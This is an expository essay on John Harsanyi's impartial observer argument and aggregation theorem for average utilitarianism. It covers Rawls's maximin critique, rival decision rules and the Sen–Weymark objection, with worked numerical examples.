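# Harsanyi's impartial observer and the argument from equal chances to average utilitarianism

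## Harsanyi's argument from equal chances to average utility

The impartial observer argument supports average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest utility per person. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) first published the argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He later shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on game theory. Harsanyi considers someone who must choose which of two societies to join, with an equal chance of becoming each person in whichever society they choose. He holds that a moral judgement about the two societies is a choice of this kind, and that a rational person would choose the society with the higher average utility.

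The 1955 paper also contains a separate argument, which economists call the aggregation theorem, that does not use the imagined chooser. Both arguments depend on a technical notion of utility.

### Utility, sums and averages

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a numerical scale from a person's choices among lotteries. A lottery here is any option with several possible outcomes and a probability for each. Economists call the numbers on this scale von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

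Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with a person who likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples somewhere between. The banana gets the number 1 and the coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. If p is close to 1, they take the lottery, and if p is close to 0, they keep the strawberry. At some value of p in between, they do not mind which they get, and that value is the utility of the strawberry. Suppose it is 0.7 and the same test gives 0.3 for the apple.

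Suppose this person is offered a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. They regard the strawberry as exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of a banana, and the apple as exactly as good as a 0.3 chance of one. Replacing each fruit with its equivalent lottery turns the coin toss into a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 0.5, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This weighted average is called the lottery's expected utility. The averaging follows from the ordinary rules for combining probabilities once a person treats equally good options as interchangeable, so the argument doesn't need to assume that people calculate averages.

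The method works only for people whose choices obey certain axioms. They can rank any two lotteries. Their ranking is transitive, so if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed (continuity). And if they prefer one lottery to another, they still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third prize (independence). The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so multiplying every number by the same positive constant and then adding the same constant to each gives a scale that describes the same choices equally well. Much of the later dispute is about whether these numbers also measure welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

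Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, and average utilitarianism by that sum divided by the number of people. Three people with utilities of 5, 3 and 1 have a total of 9 and an average of 3. Dividing two totals by the same number doesn't change their order, so the two views can disagree only when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. In those cases, Harsanyi preferred the average. For most of the history of utilitarianism, there was little argument for adding up people's utilities. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk they took this part of it for granted.

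### From Vickrey's incomes to other people's tastes

After the 1930s most economists no longer tried to measure well-being numerically and used only rankings. The vNM scale seemed to make numerical measurement possible again, but many of them denied that it had any bearing on social welfare. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who used the scale in 1948 to study how people take risks, remarked in a footnote that the quantity individuals maximise need have no special importance for public policy. Harsanyi, then a student of economics in Sydney, read their article and wrote a reply. In an interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond (2001), in *John C. Harsanyi*, he recalled that reading the article by chance had started him on the subject.

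Harsanyi replied in his 1953 paper that a moral judgement can itself be a choice under risk. When it is, the person judging has to use the utilities that describe risky choices, so those utilities do matter to ethics. Without using symbols, Harsanyi described someone choosing between social systems in "complete ignorance of what his own position" would be (quoted in Mongin 2001, *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*). He took this ignorance to mean an equal chance of getting each position. His immediate subject was the distribution of income.

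The economist William Vickrey had already proposed much the same idea. In a single paragraph of a 1945 article, he imagined a person choosing which of several economies to join, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". Friedman and Savage were criticising Vickrey in their footnote, yet Harsanyi told his interviewers that he did not know Vickrey's work until Kenneth Arrow pointed it out to him at Stanford. In *John C. Harsanyi*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Arrow (2001) calls Vickrey's passage "almost a side remark" and admits from his own experience that it was easy to overlook.

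The only thing Vickrey's chooser doesn't know is what income they will have. They keep their own tastes, including their attitude to risk, so two choosers who are equally ignorant of their place can still disagree. Suppose two people earn 100 and 4 in one economy, and both earn 49 in another. A chooser whose utility equals income prefers the first economy, because its expected utility is 52 rather than 49. A more cautious chooser, whose utility is the square root of income, prefers the second, because the first gives (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the second gives 7. To get one verdict for everybody, Vickrey has to assume that all people have the same attitude to risk. Mongin finds this hard to accept. He also makes an objection that seems to go deeper, which is that a person who judges everyone's situation by their own tastes is not detached enough from their own point of view to be making a moral judgement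 at all.

In 1953 Harsanyi's account of ignorance was not clearly different from Vickrey's. In footnote 16 of his 1955 paper, however, he requires an equal chance of being put in another person's place with regard to their "subjective attitudes and tastes" as well as their social and economic conditions. To use an example from his later work, someone who hates seafood must judge a fish lover's dinner by imagining eating it as a person who loves fish. This requirement alters the argument a good deal, since the chooser no longer brings their own preferences about food, money or work to the comparison.

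### The premises

Harsanyi gave a fuller statement in 1977, in a book and in the essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Mongin later reconstructed the argument to make all its assumptions explicit. Together, Harsanyi and Mongin give four premises, and a fifth that Harsanyi did not list.

The first is that a moral judgement is a choice made under ignorance of one's own place. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who prefers capitalism to socialism because they are a millionaire under capitalism and would probably be a badly paid official under socialism. That preference may be sensible, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. He says it would become one if the person chose without knowing which position they would occupy. Real people do know their positions, so Harsanyi asks only that they try their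 best to disregard this when they judge. He saw this as a modern form of Adam Smith's impartial and sympathetic spectator.

Under the equal-chance assumption, which Harsanyi calls the equiprobability postulate, an observer who doesn't know their place in a society of n people has probability 1/n of being each of them. This is a separate premise from the observer's ignorance, because a person can be ignorant of their place without assigning any probabilities to it. John Rawls, whose "original position" is a similar imagined choice, held this view.

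The observer must also be rational in the vNM sense, meaning that their choices among lotteries obey the vNM axioms and so maximise expected utility. One can accept the assumption of equal chances and still reject this one, and Mongin complains that critics do not always distinguish the two.

The next principle, acceptance, turns footnote 16 into a full premise. When the observer imagines being a given person, they must rank outcomes as that person does. Stating this exactly requires the idea of an extended preference, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Mongin takes an example from Amartya Sen to show how much such a preference may involve: is it worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef? Acceptance covers only comparisons within one life, so it does not settle this question. If the Muslim would rather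 eat beef than pork, the observer must prefer being that Muslim eating beef to being that Muslim eating pork. But to rank whole societies, the observer must also compare the two believers, and acceptance does not determine how.

Mongin adds a fifth premise, uniformity, to fill this gap by requiring that all observers have the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought that enough knowledge of human psychology would bring observers to agree, and his formal exposition may give the impression that the other premises are sufficient. But those premises guarantee only that each observer reaches an average, not that all observers reach the same one.

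### The derivation

The social situations being compared are x and y, and the people are numbered from 1 to n. The pair (x, j) means being person j in situation x, with j's tastes as well as j's circumstances.

Under the first two premises, the observer judges a situation x by considering a lottery L(x) that gives a 1/n chance of each of (x, 1), (x, 2), and so on up to (x, n). Situation x is morally better than y exactly when the observer prefers L(x) to L(y).

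Next comes rationality. Since the observer's preferences among such lotteries obey the vNM axioms, there is a utility function v for the observer on which every lottery is worth its expected utility. Therefore:

v(L(x)) = (1/n) v(x, 1) + (1/n) v(x, 2) + ... + (1/n) v(x, n)

So far these are all the observer's own utilities. Acceptance connects them with the people in the society. Hold j fixed and let the situation vary. The observer ranks (x, j) against (y, j) just as person j ranks x against y, and if acceptance covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes, the numbers v(x, j) form a vNM utility scale for person j. Call that scale Uj(x). Writing W(x) for the moral value of x and substituting gives Harsanyi's formula:

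W(x) = (1/n)(U1(x) + U2(x) + ... + Un(x))

With uniformity added, every observer arrives at the same W.

The formula adds utilities because the observer follows the vNM axioms. An observer who followed another rule for risky choices, such as considering only the worst outcome, would have no reason to add them, even if the chances were equal. The weight 1/n comes from the equal-chance assumption. If the observer instead had unequal probabilities p1, p2, ..., pn of being persons 1, 2, ..., n, respectively, the same steps would give the weighted sum p1U1(x) + p2U2(x) + ... + pnUn(x). Acceptance ensures that the utilities in the formula represent people's own preferences.

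The weights are equal only when everyone's utility is on the observer's scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the conversion to that scale for two people, Ann and Bob, and it can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On Ann's own scale, with the banana at 1 and the coconut at 0, the apple is at 0.6. On Bob's, the strawberry is at 0.5. Suppose also that the observer puts being Ann with a banana at 0.9 and being Ann with a coconut at 0.4. Ann's whole scale then has to fit between 0.4 and 0.9, so being Ann with an apple comes to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the corresponding endpoints for Bob are 0.8 and 0.2, being Bob with a strawberry comes to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The average is 0.6. But one unit on Ann's original scale now adds 0.25 to the average, while one unit on Bob's adds 0.3. Although the observer has given Ann and Bob equal chances, the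 relative size of their original units depends on how the observer compares being Ann with being Bob. Harsanyi was clear that his conclusion makes sense only if such comparisons between people are meaningful, and he spent a good part of both the 1955 paper and the 1977 essay arguing that they are.

### An example

Suppose all utilities have been converted to the observer's scale. Society P gives its three members utilities of 16, 4 and 1, while society Q gives each of its three members 6. The observer has a one-in-three chance of being each person in the chosen society. The expected utility is (16 + 4 + 1)/3 = 7 for P and (6 + 6 + 6)/3 = 6 for Q, so the observer picks P.

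Many readers will find this surprising, since two of the three people in P are worse off than anybody in Q, and one of them is much worse off. But the numbers are utilities, not incomes, and they already reflect whatever caution the observer has about risk. A life in Q has utility 6 on a scale where the best life in P has 16 and the worst has 1. This means that the observer regards it as exactly as good as a lottery with a one-third chance of the best life and a two-thirds chance of the worst, because 16/3 + 2/3 = 6. Society P is better than that lottery, because it offers the same one-third chance of the best life but replaces the life at 1 with the life at 4 in one of the two remaining cases. Anyone who accepts the numbers and the axioms therefore has to prefer P.

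The result also depends on the chances. If the observer has a one-half chance of being the worst-off person in P and a one-quarter chance of being each of the others, P is worth 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5. The observer now picks Q, although the utilities and the rule for handling risk are the same.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, which uses no observer or imagined ignorance, builds on a 1938 proposal by the economist Abram Bergson. Bergson suggested that society's ethical ranking of outcomes should depend on individuals' utilities, and that an outcome should rank higher when any one person's utility rises. As Arrow explains, this left the form of the dependence almost entirely open. It could be a sum, a product or something much more complicated. Harsanyi applied the same idea to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain, which rules out all but a very few forms.

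He assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries obey the vNM axioms, and that the moral or social preferences do too. To connect them, he assumes in 1955 that if every individual is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent as well. In the 1977 essay he uses a stronger condition: if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. From these premises he proves that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

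W = a1U1 + a2U2 + ... + anUn

The stronger condition makes all the weights positive, while the 1955 condition alone allows some of them to be zero or even negative. The theorem does not fix their relative size, and a change in a person's weight can offset a change in the units of that person's utility. Harsanyi adds an axiom of symmetry, that different individuals should count equally, to get equal weights.

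The online essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* illustrates the argument with two people. It compares an outcome in which each has utility 1 with a coin toss between two others, one giving them 2 and 0 and the other giving them 0 and 2. Each person's expected utility from the toss is 1, so each is indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. If society also regards the two unequal outcomes as equally good, because they differ only in who gets what, then each unequal outcome must be as good as the one where both people have 1. A social ranking that placed equal utilities higher for their own sake would break one of the premises.

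Harsanyi thought that this argument revealed less about the nature of morality than the impartial observer argument does, but that its philosophical assumptions were much weaker, "almost trivial" in his words. Its conclusion is also slightly different. If everyone's utility has the same weight, that weight can be 1, which gives the sum, or 1/n, which gives the mean. Harsanyi notes in a footnote to the 1977 essay that the theorem is equally compatible with both definitions of social utility, whereas the equal-chance model requires the mean. An observer who is certain to become exactly one of n people, with equal chances, has a 1/n chance of being each, so the observer's expected utility is the sum of their utilities divided by n.

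## The equal-chance assumption and Rawls's alternative

The impartial observer has a 1/n chance of being each of the n people in society. Harsanyi (1975) gives two different reasons for this assumption in a footnote to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. One is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to several possibilities when we have no evidence about which is true. The other is the moral principle that a judgement about society should start by giving everyone's interests the same weight. Harsanyi uses both to support the same premise, but they face different objections.

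### Ignorance or equal weight

The principle of insufficient reason goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) illustrates it with two urns that hold different proportions of black and red balls. Someone is about to draw from one of them and has no idea which. Laplace would give each urn a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, an observer who might be any of n people, and has no evidence about which, gives each a probability of 1/n.

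The observer's expected utility depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities, which is a familiar difficulty. Imagine a society with one rich person, whose utility is 16, and ninety-nine poor people with a utility of 1 each. The expected utility is (16 + 99)/100 = 1.15 if the observer assumes an equal chance of being each person, but (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 if the observer assumes an equal chance of being rich or poor. Counting people seems the obvious choice, and one can defend it by saying that individuals are the natural units. But it may appeal to us partly because we already hold the moral view that each person should count once.

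Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's reasoning, one from impartiality to ignorance and one from ignorance to equal chances. He finds neither step compelling and thinks the second is especially easy to criticise. Even Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, disagree about this second step. Some assign equal probabilities when they know nothing, while others accept any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another. Harsanyi therefore can't derive the equal probability 1/n from Bayesian decision theory alone.

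The moral reading avoids this problem, since nobody needs a theory of probability to hold that people's interests count equally. But the argument was supposed to show that everyone's utility gets the same weight, and this reading makes equal weight a premise. Mongin objects that it "begs too much of the conclusion". The vNM axioms already account for the adding, and equal chances now account for the equal weights. The only substantial step left is the use of other people's preferences in judging their lives. The observer may still help people who already believe in equal weights to picture that belief, but it gives those who doubt it no new reason to change their minds.

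### Observers with their own probabilities

Mongin prefers to take the observer's ignorance seriously and work out its consequences. In his version of the argument, each observer has their own probabilities of being the various people, and these need not be equal.

He finds these probabilities by comparing two kinds of preference. The observer ranks lotteries over lives in which the chances are stated, and these rankings fix the utilities. The observer also ranks whole societies with no stated chances of being each person, and these rankings reveal the probabilities. Suppose that when the observer compares societies, a gain of 2 for Ann on the observer's utility scale exactly makes up for a loss of 1 for Bob. The observer must then be treating Bob's place as twice as likely as Ann's. If they are the only two people, the probabilities are 1/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Bob. This method works only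 if the observer ranks the outcomes for any one person the same way in both settings.

The moral value of a situation is again a sum of utilities weighted by probabilities, as in the derivation with unequal chances, but both the probabilities and the utility scales depend on the observer. The weights are now fixed, so rescaling one person's utility can't alter them, but they are usually unequal and differ between observers. Adding the premise of uniformity gives all observers the same utilities, but their probabilities still differ. So in the earlier example, one observer can pick society P and another society Q, even though both are rational and have the same information about their place.

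Mongin also considers an observer who relies on evidence about how often the causes of people's tastes and circumstances occur. Observers might agree on these frequencies, but there is no reason to expect the frequencies to be equal for everyone.

He admits that readers may find unequal weights unpalatable, but replies that "At least, we do have an argument now." That seems right, but an observer who gives Bob twice Ann's weight on a hunch is hard to call impartial. Anyone who objects to the hunch for that reason is appealing to equal treatment, which the ignorance reading was meant to do without.

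### Rawls's original position

The philosopher John Rawls thinks that people who don't know their place in society should not use probabilities at all. In his original position, the parties agree on principles for the main institutions of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their social position, talents and aims in life from them. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and each wants to protect their own interests.

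Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties for everyone. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of wealth and power only when these benefit the worst-off group, a condition he calls the difference principle. The first has priority, so the parties can't trade basic liberties for higher incomes.

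Rawls accepts that equal chances lead to average utility. He works through the derivation himself, and adds that some imagined choice of this kind is probably needed to explain why anyone would prefer average to total utility. He objects to the probabilities, because he holds that a probability can justify a decision this important only if it rests on knowledge of particular facts, and the parties behind the veil have no such knowledge. They also have to defend their choice to their descendants, who will live with the result. He says that without a basis in fact, equal chances are only "an indirect way of stipulating" the principle of average utility.

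Rawls considers one way of giving the equal chances a factual basis. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for policy because each person's gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls replies that this requires a long run of small, independent decisions and people who move at random between social positions. His counterexample is a country that removes its tariffs on imported food to make food cheaper for industrial workers. The change may be justified on utilitarian grounds and still permanently alter the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers, so a landowner who loses by it can't expect to be an industrial worker when the next decision is made.

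### The case for maximin

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, is what people would use if an enemy were going to assign them their place. Rawls does not think that the parties should believe in such an enemy. He also says plainly that maximin is not a good general rule for uncertain choices, and becomes plausible only under three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
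- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets these conditions to a high degree. The veil of ignorance keeps the parties from knowing the probabilities. The two principles secure basic liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more. A society that maximises utility might, in some circumstances, allow serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

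Maximin picks Q over P, because the worst life in Q has utility 6 and the worst in P has utility 1. An observer who maximises expected utility can make the same choice if being worst off is likely enough. Let q be the chance of being the worst-off person in P, and let the observer divide the rest evenly between the other two places. Then P is worth:

q × 1 + ((1 − q)/2) × (16 + 4) = 10 − 9q

This is less than 6 when q is greater than 4/9, so a moderately pessimistic observer agrees with maximin here. If the best life in P had a utility of 1,000, maximin would still pick Q, but the expected-utility observer would do so only if q were more than 0.99.

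The second condition raises a difficulty. If the observer cared very little about doing better than Q, the best life in P would not have a vNM utility of 16. It might have a utility of 6.5, and P would then average (6.5 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.8, well below 6. An observer with equal chances would then choose Q without using maximin. Rawls would not put it this way, since in this part of his book he measures utility without reference to risk. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, finds that Rawls mixes two arguments here. In one, he supports his principles with considerations that a utilitarian could accept. In the other, he needs to reject continuity, the vNM axiom on which a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed.

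According to Daskal, the real disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi is over the continuity axiom. Someone who would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of slavery, whatever the reward, rejects this axiom. Daskal thinks rejecting it might vindicate part of Rawls's first principle, which concerns liberties, but does not justify the difference principle. It is harder to believe that no prize could be worth a tiny chance of a slightly lower income.

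### The separateness of persons

Rawls also objects to utilitarianism on grounds that do not depend on probabilities. A prudent person may accept a painful year for the sake of ten good ones, and this is not unfair, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. According to Rawls, utilitarians reach their view most naturally by extending this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine a sympathetic spectator who takes on everyone's desires, combines them into one system and satisfies as much of it as possible. In a society, however, one person may bear the loss and another enjoy the gain. Rawls concludes, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

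Rawls aims this objection first at the spectator of classical utilitarianism. Harsanyi's observer is slightly different, because they expect to live only one of the lives, but Rawls thinks something similar goes wrong. In an ordinary gamble, a person values all the possible prizes by their own aims. Harsanyi's observer values each life by the aims of whoever lives it, so the numbers in the average come from n different sets of aims. Rawls doubts that this average is a meaningful expectation for anybody. He calls choosers of this kind "bare-persons", who have no commitments of their own and will accept as good for them whatever the rules of comparison assign. Rawls's own parties have fundamental aims and know that they want to protect them, though they don't know what these aims are.

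Rawls's parties also differ from Harsanyi's observer in making an agreement, so they must be confident that they could keep to their principles even in the worst position. A person can gamble on an outcome without being able to promise to live with it. Someone who chooses P and ends up with a utility of 1, for example, may do everything possible to get out of the arrangement. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment.

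### Harsanyi's criticisms and Rawls's answers

In his 1975 paper, Harsanyi first applies maximin to an everyday choice. Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going is death, and the worst outcome of staying is only a poor job, so maximin requires them to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

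Rawls had already conceded that maximin is unsuitable as a general rule, and had given an even starker example. One option yields 0 or n, depending on circumstances, and the other yields 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, even when n is a million. Rawls answers that such choices don't arise for the basic institutions of a society, where the feasible arrangements are much more limited. Harsanyi replies to this sort of defence that maximin gives sensible results only where expected utility would give much the same ones.

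He then argues that nobody can avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose you can choose to receive $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both bets would be silly, since they are free. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and if you take the second, as if it is at most one half. Similarly, he says, anyone who uses maximin in the original position is acting as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person. He sees no justification for that belief. He also replies to Rawls's point about descendants that everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestors had given that one person's interests too much weight.

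Another of Harsanyi's examples is about the difference principle. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover completely if treated. Patient B has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer if treated. The difference principle gives the drug to B, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it should go to A, because it would do much more good.

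Rawls defended his principle partly by appeal to Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never only as means. Harsanyi finds this appeal forced. To treat B as a means is to use B's body or abilities for somebody else's purposes, and a doctor who gives the drug to A doesn't use B. If denying B a small benefit counted as treating B as a means, then denying A a large one would be an even clearer case of treating A as a means.

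In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replied that maximin is a "macro not a micro principle" and is not meant for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense" in a postscript. He argues that a country must also decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that this decision may affect several hundred thousand people. He asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. This is a strong answer to a distinction based on size. It less clearly answers the distinction in Rawls's book, where the two principles apply to the basic structure of society as a whole and not to the division of a fixed stock of goods.

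In the 1974 paper, Rawls also distinguishes maximin as a criterion of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. He calls them "two very different things" and says that his reasons for the criterion do not depend on the rule. Daskal notes that Rawls again denied deriving the difference principle from the rule in a 2001 restatement of his theory, and accepted some blame for the misunderstanding. If the principle does not depend on the rule, the Chicago job is no objection to it, but the pneumonia case still is, because that case tests the distribution directly.

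Harsanyi thought economists who study income tax could use maximin as an approximation to utilitarianism, because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's utilities. If such a study found that the top tax rate should be 50 per cent, he would expect the utilitarian rate to be a little lower.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

Harsanyi writes as if the only alternative to subjective probabilities were maximin or one of its relatives, but those relatives can give different answers. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that values each option at (1 − h) times its worst outcome plus h times its best, where h is a number between 0 and 1 that the chooser picks to express their optimism. Society P is then worth 1 + 15h, so it beats Q when h is more than 1/3. An obvious defect is that the middle person's utility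 doesn't count, so raising it from 4 to 15 would leave the value of P unchanged.

Leonard Savage's rule of minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more the chooser would have got from another option. Someone who chooses P and turns out to be its worst-off member gets 1 when they could have had 6, a regret of 5. Someone who chooses Q and would have been the best-off member of P has a regret of 10, so the rule favours P. Concern about the worst case therefore does not always protect the worst-off person. Peres points out that the rule can also produce preferences that are not transitive.

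A cautious observer might instead consider a range of probabilities and judge each society by the least favourable one. Suppose the chance of being worst off in P could be anything from 1/3 to 1/2, with the rest divided evenly among the other positions. The observer then values P at 5.5, using the probability of 1/2, and chooses Q. If every probability in the range is below 4/9, the observer chooses P. Harsanyi's observer considers only the probability 1/3, while an observer whose range extends to certainty makes the choice that maximin recommends.

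Many people seem to dislike unknown chances. Peres discusses an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's work, in which one urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when white wins $10. No single probability fits both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the second has less than a 0.51 chance of red, and hence more than a 0.49 chance of white. Preferring it for white implies that the second has less than a 0.49 chance of white. So Harsanyi's inference from one bet to a subjective probability doesn't hold for everybody. Peres also reports that Ken Binmore and two colleagues found that people showed less of this aversion when assured that a random process, without human interference, would settle the result.

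These experiments count against any claim that everyone automatically treats unknown chances as equal, but they don't show whether an observer should. Harsanyi's premise is about a rational chooser, and he could reply that people who favour the first urn both times are making a mistake. A $10 bet is also a poor guide to a choice that settles one's whole life.

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the probabilities but weights them differently. As Peres explains, she treats a person's attitude to risk as an element of rational choice separate from their probabilities and utilities. One version starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. In P, the observer is sure of at least 1, has a 2/3 chance of gaining 3 more, and has a 1/3 chance of gaining a further 12. With equal chances, P is worth 1 + 3 × 4/9 +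 12 × 1/9, or about 3.7, and the observer chooses Q. The example shows that equal chances need not lead the observer to maximize average utility, although the utilities here can't be vNM utilities, because those already include the person's attitude to risk.

### Deciding what the observer knows

Since the choice is imaginary, whoever describes it decides what the chooser knows. Rawls could have told his parties that a fair lottery would assign their places. They would still have been ignorant of their own positions, and nobody could have rigged the result. His objection that equal chances have no factual basis would no longer apply, because the lottery would provide one.

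Rawls's reasons for leaving the lottery out must therefore be at least partly moral. He more or less accepts this when he says that a contract theory expresses its moral conditions through its description of the initial situation. He wants principles that even the people who do worst under them could accept. Harsanyi wants everyone's interests to have equal weight in a common total, which is explicit in his second reading of equal chances. We can use decision theory to work out what follows from either description, but not to settle whether the worst-off person in P was treated fairly by being given an equal chance of being the best off.

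## What the averaged utilities measure

If the observer has an equal chance of being each person, Harsanyi's formula ranks societies by average utility. This is utilitarianism in the usual sense only if the utilities measure how well people's lives go, and do so on the same scale for everyone. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) method builds a separate scale for each person from their choices among lotteries, and it guarantees neither condition.

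### Whether observers would agree

Harsanyi thought psychology could settle comparisons of utility between people. When two people have opposite preferences, he wrote in 1955, we look for the psychological differences behind the disagreement and judge how these affect the satisfaction each person gets from each situation. In 1977 he put this more formally, using Rj for all the causes of person j's preferences and vi(x, Rj) for the utility that observer i would assign to situation x if those causes had shaped i's preferences. He argued that this function must be the same for every observer, because its form depends only on the basic psychological laws of choice and everyone is subject to the same laws.

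Harsanyi's observer only has to work out what they would prefer if they had been shaped by the causes that shaped Cleopatra. This avoids a puzzle about personal identity. If imagining being Cleopatra meant taking on her whole mind, it would be unclear whether the observer was still the one judging. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, also doubt that anyone could take on all of her relevant features.

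Harsanyi admitted that psychology was nowhere near supplying such laws. Mongin argues that such laws, even if we had them, wouldn't give observers the same preferences. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker. Suppose each understands perfectly what the other's life is like. The banker might still prefer to be the shoemaker, and the shoemaker might prefer to be the banker despite his worries. They can agree on every prediction, even on how far each life satisfies the person living it, and still rank the two lives in opposite ways. Harsanyi's laws could at most lead observers to agree on amounts of satisfaction, and observers who agree on those needn't all prefer the life with more.

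Without uniformity, observers can therefore favour different policies. Suppose a government can raise the banker from 0.5 to 0.9 on the banker's own vNM scale, or raise the shoemaker from 0.5 to 0.8 on the shoemaker's. On one observer's scale, the banker's best and worst lives are 0.8 apart and the shoemaker's are 0.4 apart. Helping the banker then adds (0.4 × 0.8)/2 = 0.16 to the average, and helping the shoemaker adds (0.3 × 0.4)/2 = 0.06, so this observer helps the banker. A second observer reverses the two distances. Helping the banker then adds 0.08 and helping the shoemaker adds 0.12, so this observer helps the shoemaker. Both observers assume equal chances, and both accept each person's ranking of his or her own possible lives.

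One way out is to compare welfare directly. If welfare is objective, well-informed observers could agree that the shoemaker is better off than the banker, whichever life they would rather have. They would also have to agree on how much better off he is, because a ranking alone is not enough to calculate an average. Mongin finds this approach more promising, but thinks people who accept it would do better to take a more direct route to ethics than the impartial observer. If we can already measure and compare everyone's welfare, it isn't clear what we learn from the observer's preferences.

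### The Sen–Weymark objection

Even if all observers used the same scale, it might not be a scale of welfare. Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it in 1991. They accept, for the sake of argument, that Harsanyi's premises lead to a sum or average of vNM utilities, but they deny that he has given any reason to think vNM utility is a linear function of welfare, meaning welfare multiplied by a positive constant, possibly with another constant added. The objection applies equally to the aggregation theorem.

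Mongin and Pivato explain the problem with a choice between $500 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. Someone who prefers the $500 must have vNM utilities that rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. For example, the utilities of $0, $500 and $1,000 might be 0, 0.6 and 1, which gives steps of 0.6 and 0.4. These steps don't show that the first $500 would do this person more good than the second, because we could represent the same preferences by cubing the utility of every option, including the coin toss. The $500 then has a value of 0.216 and the toss 0.125, so the $500 still ranks higher, but the second step is now larger than the first (0.784 against 0.216). Taking averages on the vNM scale is convenient for describing choices under risk, but the person may have chosen the $500 only because they dislike gambling.

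The difference matters for societies P and Q. Suppose that the figures from the earlier example measure welfare, so that the three people in P have 16, 4 and 1 and everyone in Q has 6. Suppose also that vNM utility is the square root of welfare. The averages are now:

P: (√16 + √4 + √1)/3 = (4 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.33

Q: (√6 + √6 + √6)/3 = √6 ≈ 2.45

The observer picks Q, even though P has the higher average welfare (7 against 6). Harsanyi's premises all still hold, and the observer maximises average vNM utility, but the result is a form of prioritarianism rather than average utilitarianism. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. When utility is the square root of welfare, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 4 counts for as much as raising it from 4 to 9.

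Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise, but think his premises still establish an important link between the right attitude to risk and the right attitude to inequality. If it is reasonable to be neutral about risks to one's own welfare, we get utilitarianism, and if it is reasonable to be cautious, we get prioritarianism. This link matters even to someone who rejects Harsanyi's own conclusion.

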